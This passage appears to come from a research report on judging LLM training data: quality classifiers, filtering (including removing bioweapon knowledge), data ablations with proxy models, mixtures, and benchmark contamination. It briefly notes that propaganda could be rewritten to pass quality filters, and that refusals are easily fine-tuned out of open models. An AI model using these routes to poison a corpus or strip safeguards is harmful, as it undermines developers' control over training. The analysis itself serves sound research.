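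The survey's main criticism is that most researchers judge synthetic data only by whether a model trained on it scores better on some task. Methods that examine the data itself are less developed, and many use a language model to score it, which introduces that model's biases. Better task scores can also hide model collapse, the gradual loss of skills that can occur when models train on their own output for several generations.

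Coverage also varies by data type. The survey's overview lists fairness measures only for tables, privacy measures only for tables and for structured data such as graphs and logs, and provenance only for images and video. It lists none of the three for text. If subliminal learning is a real risk, provenance may be the most important of these missing measures, because a dataset could pass every listed check for text and still transmit a trait.

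The survey covers representative papers chosen to span different methods of generating data, not the whole literature, so a dimension that looks neglected may well have received attention in other papers. But the general point is convincing. *QVAC Genesis III*, for example, supports its claim of diversity with a test of repeated wording.

### Removing harmful content

Finding a fault in a corpus doesn't prove that it causes a fault in the model. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 papers on models that write code and found 12 recurring links between faults in the training data and faults in the output, such as an obsolete function that appears in both. These links are plausible, and some experiments confirm that filtering or rewriting data can improve a model's code. But few of the studies changed one property of the data while keeping everything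 else the same, so for many of the links it isn't clear how much a cleaner corpus would help.

Some recent evidence suggests that filtering training data may help less than people expect. In July 2026, researchers tested filtering on OLMo 3, an open model. They chose habits that seemed to appear after instruction tuning, such as telling distressed users that their feelings are valid, presenting both sides of a question, and using bold type. They scored 25,000 training examples for how much each was likely to contribute to a habit, removed the top 10 or 25 percent, and trained again. For most habits, this worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random. Removing all bold type from the training examples didn't reduce the share of answers that used it, and a model trained only on programming problems also told users that their feelings were valid.

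The researchers concluded that filtering works much worse than one would expect. That seems right for these habits, but their results suggest a narrower explanation. Before instruction tuning, OLMo 3 had already been through an intermediate training stage that included instructions and worked reasoning. When the researchers gave the model from that stage the beginning of a reply, it often continued with the habit in question. The instruction-tuning examples apparently brought out habits the model had already learned, so filtering out those examples couldn't remove the habits. When the researchers started from a model without the intermediate stage, training only on a narrow subject reproduced the habits less well.

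Filtering did, however, reduce refusals, which the model seems to have learned largely from the later examples. The same methods also worked, some of them very well, against the risky financial advice, where the harmful examples were distinct and new to the model. The result for bold type is less certain than the others. In a quick, informal repetition, the model used far more bold type before instruction tuning than the researchers had reported, and removing bold type from the right examples did help. The experiment was also small, with LoRA training on about 1 percent of the instruction data.

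Filtering seems more promising for dangerous knowledge, provided that developers do it before pretraining. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* removed text relevant to biological weapons from the pretraining data of several models. It then fine-tuned the models on 300 million tokens of specialist papers on the same subject, as someone might do to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models improved but still scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered baseline on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. The check was demanding because the test questions came from the same kind of papers.

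The researchers don't claim the protection would survive unlimited training on good data, but they hope it's enough to stop people who have little data of their own. Refusals, by contrast, are fairly easy to remove from an open model by fine-tuning.

This result plausibly differs from the one for OLMo 3 because a model can't recall the details of an experiment that is missing from its training data, whereas politeness and balance are present in some form in millions of documents. Even to remove knowledge, a filter has to be very thorough. If a corpus contains a million relevant documents, a filter that catches 99 percent of them leaves 10,000. A wider filter would catch more, but it would also remove biology that doctors and students need. And if an application lets the model search the web, the model can retrieve the removed papers there.

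## Scoring the quality of documents

Most of what developers remove from a web crawl is menus, advertisements, spam and other text that they expect to be of little use for training, rather than dangerous material. They filter it out by scoring each document and keeping those that pass a threshold.

The scores can come from hand-written rules, a small language model, a classifier, a large language model or human readers. Each costs more per document than the one before. Developers usually run the cheap scorers on every document and the expensive ones on a sample.

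### Five ways to score a document

A rule takes the raw text and returns pass or fail. One common rule keeps a document only if it contains at least two occurrences of words such as "the", "of" and "with". This removes lists of product codes and most text in other languages. It would also remove a recipe that reads "Flour 200 g, butter 100 g. Mix, chill, bake 20 min", and keep an advertisement that reads "Win the holiday of a lifetime".

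Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured how much of a sample from Common Crawl survives some standard filters:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| at least two common English words | 50.4% |
| limit on repeated lines, paragraphs and phrases | 45.3% |
| classifier that recognises English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar filters) | 13% |
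| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, duplicate removal and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

A perplexity filter takes in the tokens and measures how badly a small language model predicts them. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to token i. If every token has a probability of 0.02, the perplexity is 50, and if every token has a probability of 0.001, it is 1,000. Developers often train the small model on a trusted source and discard documents above a chosen perplexity. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), when that source is Wikipedia, the filter mostly keeps Standard American English written in the third person and in a neutral, semi-formal tone. Low perplexity can also indicate poor quality, because a page that repeats one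 ordinary sentence a hundred times is very easy to predict.

A quality classifier takes a numerical summary of a document and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. To turn these scores into a filter, developers score a sample of the crawl, choose a threshold that only the top 10 percent exceed, for example, and keep every document above it. This threshold is relative to the crawl, so about a tenth of the documents pass even if the whole crawl is poor.

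A large language model can grade documents against written criteria, for example from 0 to 5 for educational value. Grading a whole crawl this way would cost too much, so developers have the model grade a sample and train a small model to imitate the grades. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used English dataset, was built this way, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the grader. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec et al., 2026) reports that FineWeb-Edu matched the results of 350 billion tokens of raw English text with a tenth as many tokens.

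Only human readers can check a claim in a library or by contacting the author. They are also by far the slowest scorers, so in pretraining they mainly write the criteria and check the other scoring methods on small samples.

### What a classifier's score measures

Many recent open datasets depend on a quality classifier. Developers train such a classifier on equal numbers of documents from a trusted reference set and from the raw crawl. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers, and the classifier learns to use these numbers to tell the two groups apart. It works much like a probe, except that its input is a document's embedding instead of a model's activations.

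An ideal classifier would give a document x the score

s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x))

where p_HQ is the document's probability under the reference set ("high quality") and p_LQ is its probability under the raw crawl ("low quality"). Suppose one document has probabilities of 0.02 and 0.001. Its score is 0.02/0.021, or 0.95. Another has probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05 and scores 0.10/0.15, or 0.67. A threshold of 0.9 would discard this document, although it is five times more typical of the reference set. Real documents have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratio affects the score, and here the ratios are 20 and 2.

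A high score therefore means that a document is unusual for the crawl as well as plausible for the reference set. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a study from Apple and Oxford first posted in 2025, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) used these scores to filter a web corpus with five different reference sets. They kept various fractions of the documents and trained models with 350 million parameters on the results. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, except when the reference set was mathematical web pages, where the strictest filter did worse than a looser one.

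If filtering worked by bringing the training data closer to the reference set, the models should also have become better at predicting the reference set. For a model that has learned the filtered data perfectly, the loss on the reference set is

H(HQ) + KL(HQ ‖ filtered)

The first term, the entropy of the reference set, is the same for every filter. The second term measures how far the filtered data is from the reference set. As the filter became stricter, the loss first fell and then rose, except when ARC-Easy itself was the reference set. For two of the reference sets, some models trained on strictly filtered data predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl. The loss is only a rough measure of distance because models this small don't learn their data perfectly. Still, the benchmark scores and the loss clearly moved in different directions.

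Nait Saada and colleagues' explanation is that the classifier filters the reference set too. Even a trusted collection contains some documents that resemble ordinary web text, like the second document in the example. A strict threshold removes similar documents from the crawl, so the model gets worse at predicting the ones in the reference set. To check this, the researchers sorted one reference set into ten groups by score. As the filter tightened, the loss on the highest-scoring group kept falling, while the loss on the lowest-scoring group rose sharply. The highest-scoring documents were also the most similar to ARC-Easy, which explains the better benchmark results.

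The mix of documents in the filtered data also differs from the mix in the reference set. Filtering only removes documents, so those that remain keep the relative proportions they had in the crawl. With a threshold of 0.5, both kinds of document in the example survive, and the second is 50 times as common as the first (0.05 against 0.001), but in the reference set it is only five times as common.

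Another method, importance sampling, draws documents from the crawl to match the distribution of the reference set. It gave lower loss on the reference set, as intended. But when the reference set was OpenOrca, a large collection of instructions and answers, it gave worse benchmark results than the classifier.

Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filtered data can be better than the reference set itself, even when reference data is plentiful. In the supporting experiment, they used OpenOrca to select the best 20 percent of the crawl and treated that selection as a new, very large reference set. A model trained directly on it scored 50.1 percent. When they instead used it to train a second classifier and kept only the top 1 percent, the resulting model scored 53.8 percent. However, the new reference set was itself fairly loosely filtered web text, so the result shows that a second, stricter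 round of filtering helped, but not that filtered web text would beat an equally large collection that experts had chosen by hand.

Classifiers can also learn differences unrelated to quality. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier trained on these texts gave higher scores to short documents. This bias disappeared only when the web pages in its training data were as short as the OpenOrca texts.

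### The data-conditioning test

Nait Saada and colleagues then asked whether the scores measure quality in any general sense. They propose a test called data-conditioning. A clean dataset passes against a dirty one if training on the clean data gives a lower (or equal) loss on the dirty data than training on the dirty data itself:

L(θ_clean, D_dirty) ≤ L(θ_dirty, D_dirty)

Here θ_clean and θ_dirty are the parameters after training on the same number of examples from the clean and dirty datasets. Because real training is imperfect, the model trained on clean data can sometimes predict the dirty data better than the model trained on dirty data. This would be impossible with perfect training and enough data, since no model can predict the dirty data better than the best one fitted to it.

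To see whether the test detects known differences in quality, the researchers made datasets with the tokens of some documents scrambled. Models trained on datasets with fewer scrambled documents mostly did better, even when tested on datasets with more. Models trained without any scrambled documents were the exception, presumably because they never learned what scrambled text looks like.

Classifier scores failed the test because training on higher-scoring documents didn't reliably help a model predict lower-scoring ones. When the researchers divided the crawl into bands by score, some of the middle bands did better on the test than both the top 5 percent and the bottom 30 percent.

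The test is very demanding, so failing it doesn't make the scores useless. Excellent French novels would fail it against mediocre German ones, since learning French is poor preparation for predicting German. The failure suggests that high-scoring and low-scoring web pages differ in topic and style as well as in how clean they are. A developer may still want more high-scoring pages, but should probably say that the score measures similarity to certain tasks rather than quality.

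### Raising a score by changing the style

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (May 2026) tested how much style alone affects quality scores. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 random web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change the presentation but not the information. They scored both versions with three classifiers trained to imitate a language model's grades for educational value.

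All three classifiers gave the rewritten versions higher scores. On a scale of 0 to 5, the average from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from two Nvidia classifiers rose from about 1.2 to 1.6. Developers typically keep documents that score at least 3, so the number of documents that reach that threshold matters more than the average increase. Depending on the classifier, between 5 and 7 percent of the rewritten documents reached it even though the originals had scored 2 or less. The average score also rose in each of 26 subject areas.

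Part of the increase in score may be justified. A student would probably learn more from a well-organised article than from the same facts scattered between menus and advertisements. The rewriting model may also have added or corrected something despite its instructions. But someone who wanted to get propaganda into a training corpus could raise its score in the same way, by having a language model rewrite it cheaply.

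Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked whether the fault lies with the small classifiers or with the large model whose grades they were trained to reproduce. Three people graded 100 documents by the same criteria as the large model, and their grades were 0.77 points lower on average. Some of the small classifiers' inflated scoring may therefore come from the large model's grades. That gap doesn't apply to the web in general, because the researchers chose documents whose scores changed most when rewritten. The graders were also master's students on a language-technology course, and teachers might have graded differently.

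### How strict the filter should be

Choosing a threshold requires knowing how much computation is available. Mohri and colleagues trained models of various sizes on a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on its five filtered versions. For the smallest models, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. But for models with at least 330 million parameters, it gave the lowest loss if training lasted long enough.

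Repetition probably explains much of this. The strictest filter left about 14 million tokens, so a training run of 10 billion tokens would go through them about 700 times, compared with 15 times for the unfiltered sample. At some point, a model learns more from a bad new document than from another pass over a good one it has already seen. Mohri and colleagues found that adding documents with their words in random order could also help a large enough model, perhaps because "France" and "Paris" still appear together.

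They experimented on samples of up to 10 billion tokens and predict that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection without filtering could become the best choice at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token, that is enough to train a model with 70 trillion parameters on the whole collection ten times, so developers with ordinary computing budgets still have good reason to filter.

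*Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a German study, supports this. It found that several passes over a small, strictly filtered set beat a single pass over a larger and looser one, with gains continuing even after seven passes. The two results are compatible because seven passes are far fewer than 700. A threshold that suits one model can therefore be wrong for another trained on the same crawl.

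### Dialects and smaller languages

A filter also affects whose writing a model learns from. The best-known study of this, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022), rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, a classifier that separated books, Wikipedia and popular web pages from the general crawl. The study applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers.

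Articles from larger schools in urban, educated and wealthy areas got higher scores. With other factors held constant, a school in an entirely rural county would score about 7 percentage points lower than one in an entirely urban county. The factors studied explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools, and topic had a much larger effect. Among opinion pieces, one entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food.

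The scores also bore little relation to other measures of quality. Articles from factually unreliable news outlets scored about the same as articles from reliable ones. In English-language exam essays, the question a student answered predicted the score far better than the examiners' grade did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and drama scored lower than amateur fan fiction.

Even a small difference between the average scores of two groups of documents can matter when a filter is strict. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, but one group's average is lower by a fifth of a standard deviation. A threshold that keeps half of the higher group keeps 42 percent of the lower one, while a threshold that keeps 1 percent of the higher group keeps only 0.58 percent of the lower one, a rate more than 40 percent lower.

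Gururangan and colleagues looked at where the schools were, not at whether the articles used a dialect. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) nevertheless cites their study as evidence that filters disproportionately reject non-standard varieties of a language. A bias against dialects is still likely because the reference texts are mostly formal. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) also cites two studies in which removing toxic text from the training data marginalised dialects and mentions of minority groups. The Straattaal paper associates the shortage of non-standard text in training data with weaker performance in those varieties.

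Smaller languages have a further problem, because they may not have enough good text to train a classifier at all. Turki and colleagues tested whether a classifier could learn quality in some languages and apply it to others. They used an embedding model that gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings in different languages. Then they trained classifiers on Nordic languages or on Romance languages other than French, used each to filter French web text, and trained a model with a billion parameters on the result:

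| Classifier used on the French text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 39.5% |
| trained on French | 40.9% |
| trained on Romance languages without French | 40.6% |
| trained on Nordic languages | 41.5% |

The gap between the Nordic and French classifiers is too small to show that Swedish and Danish training data works better for French than French data does. Changing the random seed used to sample the classifier's training data shifted French results by 0.8 points, which is more than that gap. The result does suggest that a classifier can work in a language it was not trained on. Turki and colleagues acknowledge that what transfers between languages may be as superficial as the layout of Wikipedia articles.

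Tests of the filtered data covered only French, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese, which all have plenty of text, so the benefit for languages with little text is untested. The best share of documents to keep also varied between languages. With a classifier trained on many languages, keeping 15 percent of French documents instead of 10 raised accuracy from 40.6 to 42.1 percent. In Arabic, where less text was available, keeping 56 percent worked better than keeping 10 percent and repeating it ten times.

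*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (October 2026) reported that classifiers derived from English ones performed about as well as native multilingual ones, but their scores shifted in languages outside the training data. A classifier can rank the documents of a new language correctly and still give them all very low scores. On French text, for example, nine-tenths of the Nordic classifier's scores were below 0.027, so a fixed threshold of 0.5 for every language would have discarded almost all the French. Setting a separate threshold for each language avoids this, but someone must then decide how much of each language to keep.

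### Why good documents can make a poor dataset

Every method so far scores one document at a time, but a model learns from the whole collection. Suppose a developer has room for 1,000 articles, and chemistry articles score 0.9 while articles on cooking, law and football score 0.7. Keeping the highest-scoring articles maximizes the average score, but it selects 1,000 chemistry articles and leaves the model with no articles on the other three subjects.

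*Learning from the Best, Differently* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that training on only the highest-scoring documents can give worse results than sampling from a wider pool. The researchers scored web documents by perplexity and trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The model trained on the highest-scoring 100 billion tokens averaged 62.7 percent on five benchmarks, slightly below the 63.2 percent for a random selection. Sampling 100 billion tokens from the highest-scoring 700 billion gave 63.9 percent. The differences are small, but the same pattern appeared with other scores. In these cases, the top-scored documents were unusually similar to one another.

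Combining several criteria doesn't solve the problem if they all favour the same documents. He et al. had a GPT model grade documents on 11 criteria, such as coherence, depth and factual accuracy, and found that many of the grades were correlated. They used principal component analysis to turn the grades into new, uncorrelated scores, then selected the best documents on each of the first four. A model trained on these documents beat one trained on randomly selected documents on all five benchmarks. But each new score mixes the original criteria, so it's hard to explain what a document did well on.

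An assessor therefore needs measures of the whole dataset too. Wu lists several properties that document scores can miss:

- Diversity is how much the documents vary.
- Balance is how fairly they represent different groups, topics and languages.
- Coverage is whether they include what the model will need in use.

One measure of diversity, the Vendi score, works from a table of how similar each document is to every other. It can be read as an effective number of different documents:

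V = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the similarity table divided by the number of documents. Four completely different documents give four eigenvalues of 0.25 and a score of 4. Two pairs of identical documents give two eigenvalues of 0.5 and a score of 2. The result depends on how the software measures similarity, and a diverse collection can still be full of nonsense.

A diverse corpus can still be unbalanced. It could contain documents in 100 languages and be 95 percent English. Filters can make an imbalance worse. For example, FineWeb-Edu's classifier gives much higher scores to science than to many other subjects. The classifier may be fine for a tutoring application, but it would be a poor choice for one that has to understand everyday conversation.

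### When annotators disagree

Human judgement plays a larger part in post-training. Developers often ask several people to judge the same answer or pair of answers, and treat their agreement as a sign of quality. Wu lists annotation agreement among the common measures of data quality.

Raw agreement can mislead because people also agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

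Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected if the two people answered independently. Suppose they compare answers A and B to many questions, each prefers A half the time, and they agree on 80 percent. Chance would give 50 percent agreement, so κ is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. Now suppose they label answers as safe or unsafe, each labels 90 percent safe, and they again agree on 80 percent. Chance would give 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 percent, so κ is −0.02/0.18, or about −0.11, which means they agree slightly less often than expected by chance.

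When people disagree about a question that has a right answer, such as a sum, at least one of them is wrong, and a developer should find the mistake or remove the item. But two people can disagree about which of two condolence letters is kinder without either being wrong. Removing every such item would leave the model with only easy choices to learn from and make people's preferences look more consistent than they are.

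Taking a majority vote loses information too. Suppose 6 of 10 people prefer answer A. If developers record only the majority's choice, training pushes a model that predicts preferences towards certainty that A is better. If they keep all ten votes, the average loss is

−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

where p is the predicted probability that a person prefers A. This is lowest at p = 0.6, so the model learns that opinion is divided.

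Even the full vote doesn't show why opinion is divided. An even split could mean that people guessed because the instructions were unclear, or that beginners wanted a detailed explanation and experts a short one. Asking the same people again after a few weeks helps to separate these cases, because people who guessed will often change their answers, while people with a real preference will mostly repeat them. If the preferences are real, developers can record who the answer was for and train the model to take that into account.

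Annotators can agree closely and still judge quality badly. People who share a background may share a blind spot, and tired annotators may all choose the longer answer. The same caution applies to the language models that developers use to grade instruction data, a practice Wang and colleagues describe. Two copies of one model will agree with each other far more often than two people do, but they will also make the same mistakes.

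## Judging data by training models on it

Document scores only predict how useful a text will be for training. To measure usefulness directly, developers train identical models on different datasets and compare the results. These experiments, called data ablations, also reflect properties of the whole dataset, such as diversity, that document scores don't measure. They are expensive, so developers usually run them on small models and assume that the results hold for large ones.

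### A fair comparison

The models should have the same architecture and train on the same number of tokens. Otherwise, a better result might come from something other than the data.

Mi, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *AI can Autonomously Evolve Pretraining Data Curation*, used such a comparison to test Darwin-CC, a corpus of academic web pages that a language model had cleaned. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens each, with the same settings, and averaged the scores on 18 benchmarks:

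| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Darwin-CC | 44.1 |
| DCLM | 42.4 |
| the Darwin-CC pages before cleaning | 40.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 36.5 |
| Ultra-FineWeb | 36.3 |

The comparison with the uncleaned pages isolates the effect of cleaning, which was about 4 points. The comparison with DCLM mixes that effect with any effect of subject matter, because Darwin-CC contains only pages on mathematics, computer science, medicine and other sciences, while DCLM covers different subjects. Three of the 18 benchmarks test medical knowledge.

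Chance also affects the scores. Two runs on the same data produce different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the documents are random. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) found that scores from repeated runs of a model with a billion parameters could have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points on most benchmarks. With one run per dataset, the difference in scores between two equally good datasets would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Averaging three runs per dataset would reduce this to 1.6, and averaging over many benchmarks should reduce it further.

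Mi and colleagues estimate that properly testing one cleaning strategy takes thousands of processor-hours. Large models need far more, because computation grows with both parameters and tokens. A model with 100 times as many parameters, trained on 10 times as many tokens, needs 1,000 times the computation. A developer with dozens of candidate datasets can't train a large model on each one and has to use proxy models, which are small models that stand in for the large one.

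### How often small runs pick the better dataset

*DataDecide* is the most extensive open test of this practice. Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora, using three random seeds. The corpora included C4, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, as well as versions with different filters and mixtures. Each model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, or about 100 billion tokens for the largest.

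The 25 corpora form 300 pairs. For each pair, the researchers checked whether results from small models correctly predicted which corpus would give a billion-parameter model the better average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Predictions from models with 150 million parameters were correct about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Each of these small runs takes about 2 percent of the computation of a large one, so testing all 25 corpora takes little more than half the computation of one large run.

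That is a good trade-off, although the ranking still gets about 60 of the 300 pairs wrong. Mistakes between corpora with nearly equal results would do little harm, but a ranking from a single model size can't detect a corpus that gives worse results at small sizes and better results at larger ones. A curve fitted to several sizes could in principle detect this. The researchers tried eight ways of fitting such curves, and none picked the better corpus more reliably than the simple ranking did with the same amount of computation.

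The choice of measure made a larger difference. A small model might give the right answer to a question a probability of 0.20 after training on one corpus and 0.24 after training on another, while giving a wrong answer 0.30 both times. Its accuracy on the question is zero both times, but the probabilities show that it learned more from the second corpus. With measures based on answer probabilities, proxies that used only 0.01 percent of the large model's computation identified the better corpus more than 80 percent of the time on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag (a test of common sense) and two programming benchmarks.

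The same change didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks. As the proxies approached the size of the target model, ordinary accuracy tended to become the better predictor. Results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were hard to predict with any of the smaller models.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ran models on worked solutions and measured how well they predicted each token. Some of their measures give more weight to rare tokens or to places where the model is uncertain. With proxy models of 4 to 90 million parameters, the best measure ranked the *DataDecide* corpora as accurately as benchmark scores that required about 10,000 times as much computation.

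These results cover only target models with a billion parameters. Going from 150 million to a billion is less than a sevenfold increase, and commercial models can be hundreds of times larger than these targets.

### Why identical settings can mislead

Using the same settings for every dataset can favour some of them. The most important setting appears to be the learning rate, which determines the size of each training step. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared DCLM with a more strictly deduplicated version of it, using a model with 125 million parameters. DCLM did better at one common learning rate but did worse at a slightly higher one.

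A single training step shows how this can happen. The step changes the loss on the validation text, which the model doesn't train on, by approximately

Δ = −ηa + (η²/2)c

where a measures how well the step's direction suits the validation text and c measures how sharply the loss curves along the way. Say dataset A has a = 1 and c = 20, and dataset B has a = 0.8 and c = 4. At η = 0.001, A lowers the loss by 0.00099 and B by 0.00080. At η = 0.05, A lowers it by 0.025 and B by 0.035, so B now looks better.

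Developers of large models tune such settings for the dataset they have chosen. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that an ablation should identify the dataset that produces the best model when the settings are tuned for it. Since tuning every proxy would take a lot of compute, they recommend training proxies at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested this on 23 datasets, comparing the proxies with tuned models of up to a billion parameters. For three types of proxy, the correlation between the proxy's ranking of the datasets and a large model's ranking rose from below 0.75 to above 0.92.

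This remedy is promising and takes little compute, but the test may have favoured it. The researchers say that a ranking at very low learning rates mostly reflects how closely the training data resembles the validation text. Their main validation text came from the Pile, and ten of the 23 datasets were mixtures of the Pile's sources. However, rankings also improved on almost all the other measures, including benchmarks.

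The same criticism applies to *DataDecide*, which used a formula to set the learning rate for each model size. Some of its winning corpora might change if the large models' hyperparameters were tuned separately for each corpus.

### Predicting the best mixture

Developers also have to decide how much of each kind of text to use. They can't test every combination of web pages, code, books and papers, so they test some and predict how the rest would perform. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) describes one method, RegMix, which draws random mixtures, trains a small model on each, and fits a regression that predicts the loss from the proportions. RegMix then looks for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss.

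If the training data had only web text and code, three proxy runs would be enough for a simple version. If the loss is 3.10 with 10 percent code, 3.00 with 30 percent and 3.06 with 50 percent, the parabola through these points is lowest at 32.5 percent code.

The method assumes that a mixture that is relatively good for a small model stays relatively good for a large one. According to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a good small proxy model has to be as similar as possible to the main model in its architecture, training settings and data. This conflicts with the aim of using little compute for the proxy. The best mixture may also change during training. *RegMix-D* (2026) tries to predict these changes from the whole loss curve of each proxy run instead of its final value.

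Such methods have moved beyond toy models. Chen, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, validated theirs at scale for the open model OLMo 3.

A proxy run can easily fail to show that the full run will need more text of some kind than exists. If the full run uses a trillion tokens, a mixture with 32.5 percent code requires 325 billion tokens of code. A developer with only 50 billion would have to go through them six and a half times. A proxy trained on a billion tokens needs only 325 million tokens of code, so none would have to be repeated. *LinMix* (2026) notes that repetition brings diminishing returns beyond a few passes, and that some developers limit each source's share so that nothing repeats in the full run.

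### When good data runs out

Strict filters cause the same problem because they leave less text. In 2024, Goyal and colleagues argued that the right strictness depends on the computing budget. With models trained on images and text, they found that looser filters worked better as the budget grew.

An invented example shows why. A crawl contains 100 billion tokens. On a first reading, the best 10 billion are worth 3 points per billion, the next 40 billion are worth 1.5, and the remaining 50 billion are worth 0.2. Each further pass over the same text is worth 80 percent of the pass before. The total value then depends on the filter and on how many tokens the model reads:

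| Tokens read | Best 10 billion only | Best 50 billion | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 30 | 18 | 10 |
| 50 billion | 101 | 90 | 50 |
| 100 billion | 134 | 162 | 100 |
| 200 billion | 148 | 266 | 180 |
| 2,000 billion | 150 | 450 | 494 |

The strict filter works better with small budgets because the model trains on the best text first. But the value of the text can never exceed 150 for the strict filter or 450 for the best 50 billion, however often the model trains on it.

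Mohri and colleagues shrank the crawl and its filtered versions by the same factor to preserve this effect in small experiments. With a billion-parameter model, the unfiltered text began to do better than the RefinedWeb version after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion, and ten through 10 billion. Equally long runs on the much smaller RefinedWeb versions would repeat them about 8, 23 and 77 times, respectively. The unfiltered text therefore needs more passes to overtake as the corpus grows, and with an 80-million-parameter model it never did so on the largest sample. Their forecast for the whole crawl extrapolates far beyond these experiments.

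The result also depends on how much of the discarded text is false. If the training data often repeats that Copenhagen is the capital of France, the model will probably learn it. The researchers had GPT-5-mini compare crawled documents with exam questions on four subjects, and found that at least ten times as many documents supported the right answer as contradicted it. This is reassuring for exam subjects, but perhaps less so for subjects that attract propaganda. Their main measure was the loss on ordinary text, which doesn't measure the benefit of filtering out private data or dangerous knowledge.

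*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that training once on unfiltered text beat training repeatedly on strictly filtered text, but it concludes that an intermediate filter with some repetition is probably better than either. It also found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, overfit more to repeated data than dense models do. Ablations on dense proxy models could therefore lead developers to repeat data too much when training a mixture-of-experts model.

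Even a small difference in model size can change which number of repetitions works best. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports that, for text derived from Wikipedia, a model with 35 million parameters had a lower loss with 36 repetitions than with 24. With 80 million parameters, the loss was lower with 24 repetitions by 0.139, which is a large difference.

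### Contaminated benchmarks

An ablation is only as reliable as the benchmark used to compare the models. If one corpus contains some of the benchmark's questions and answers, a model trained on it may recall the answers instead of working them out. For example, if 5 percent of the questions are in the corpus and the model answers 90 percent of those correctly instead of 50 percent, its score rises by 2 points, more than the gap between Darwin-CC and DCLM.

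Mi and colleagues did not remove benchmark questions from Darwin-CC. They argue that cleaning is unlikely to have changed the contamination much. This is a good defence of comparing Darwin-CC with the uncleaned pages, but not of comparing it with DCLM, which may contain a different number of benchmark questions.

The usual way to detect contamination is to search the corpus for long word sequences from the benchmark, such as any eight words in a row. This finds copies but, like MinHash, misses paraphrases. For example, it would not match "A train travels 30 miles at 60 miles an hour; how long does the journey take?" with "At 60 mph, what is the travel time for a 30-mile rail trip?", because the two share no sequence of eight words. It would also miss translations. Searching for shorter sequences finds more paraphrases but also flags many uncontaminated documents.

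Comparing embeddings can catch paraphrases of test questions, but it can also flag legitimate practice questions. For example, a question about travelling 40 miles at 60 miles an hour would have almost the same embedding as a test question with different numbers.

Another check is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If one model drops from 70 to 58 percent on the new questions and another only from 66 to 65, the first probably owed part of its lead to familiarity with the original questions. This check also works when the training data contains paraphrases of the original questions, but writing new ones takes a lot of work, and they may turn out harder than intended.

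### Broken benchmarks

A benchmark can also mark correct answers wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems in which automatic tests check a model's solution. OpenAI examined 138 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4 percent had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. In another audit that year, OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, were broken.

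Broken tasks that every model fails make good data harder to recognise. If 30 percent of tasks are unsolvable, two models that solve 50 and 54 percent of the remaining tasks score only 35 and 37.8 percent overall, and chance can more easily hide the smaller difference.

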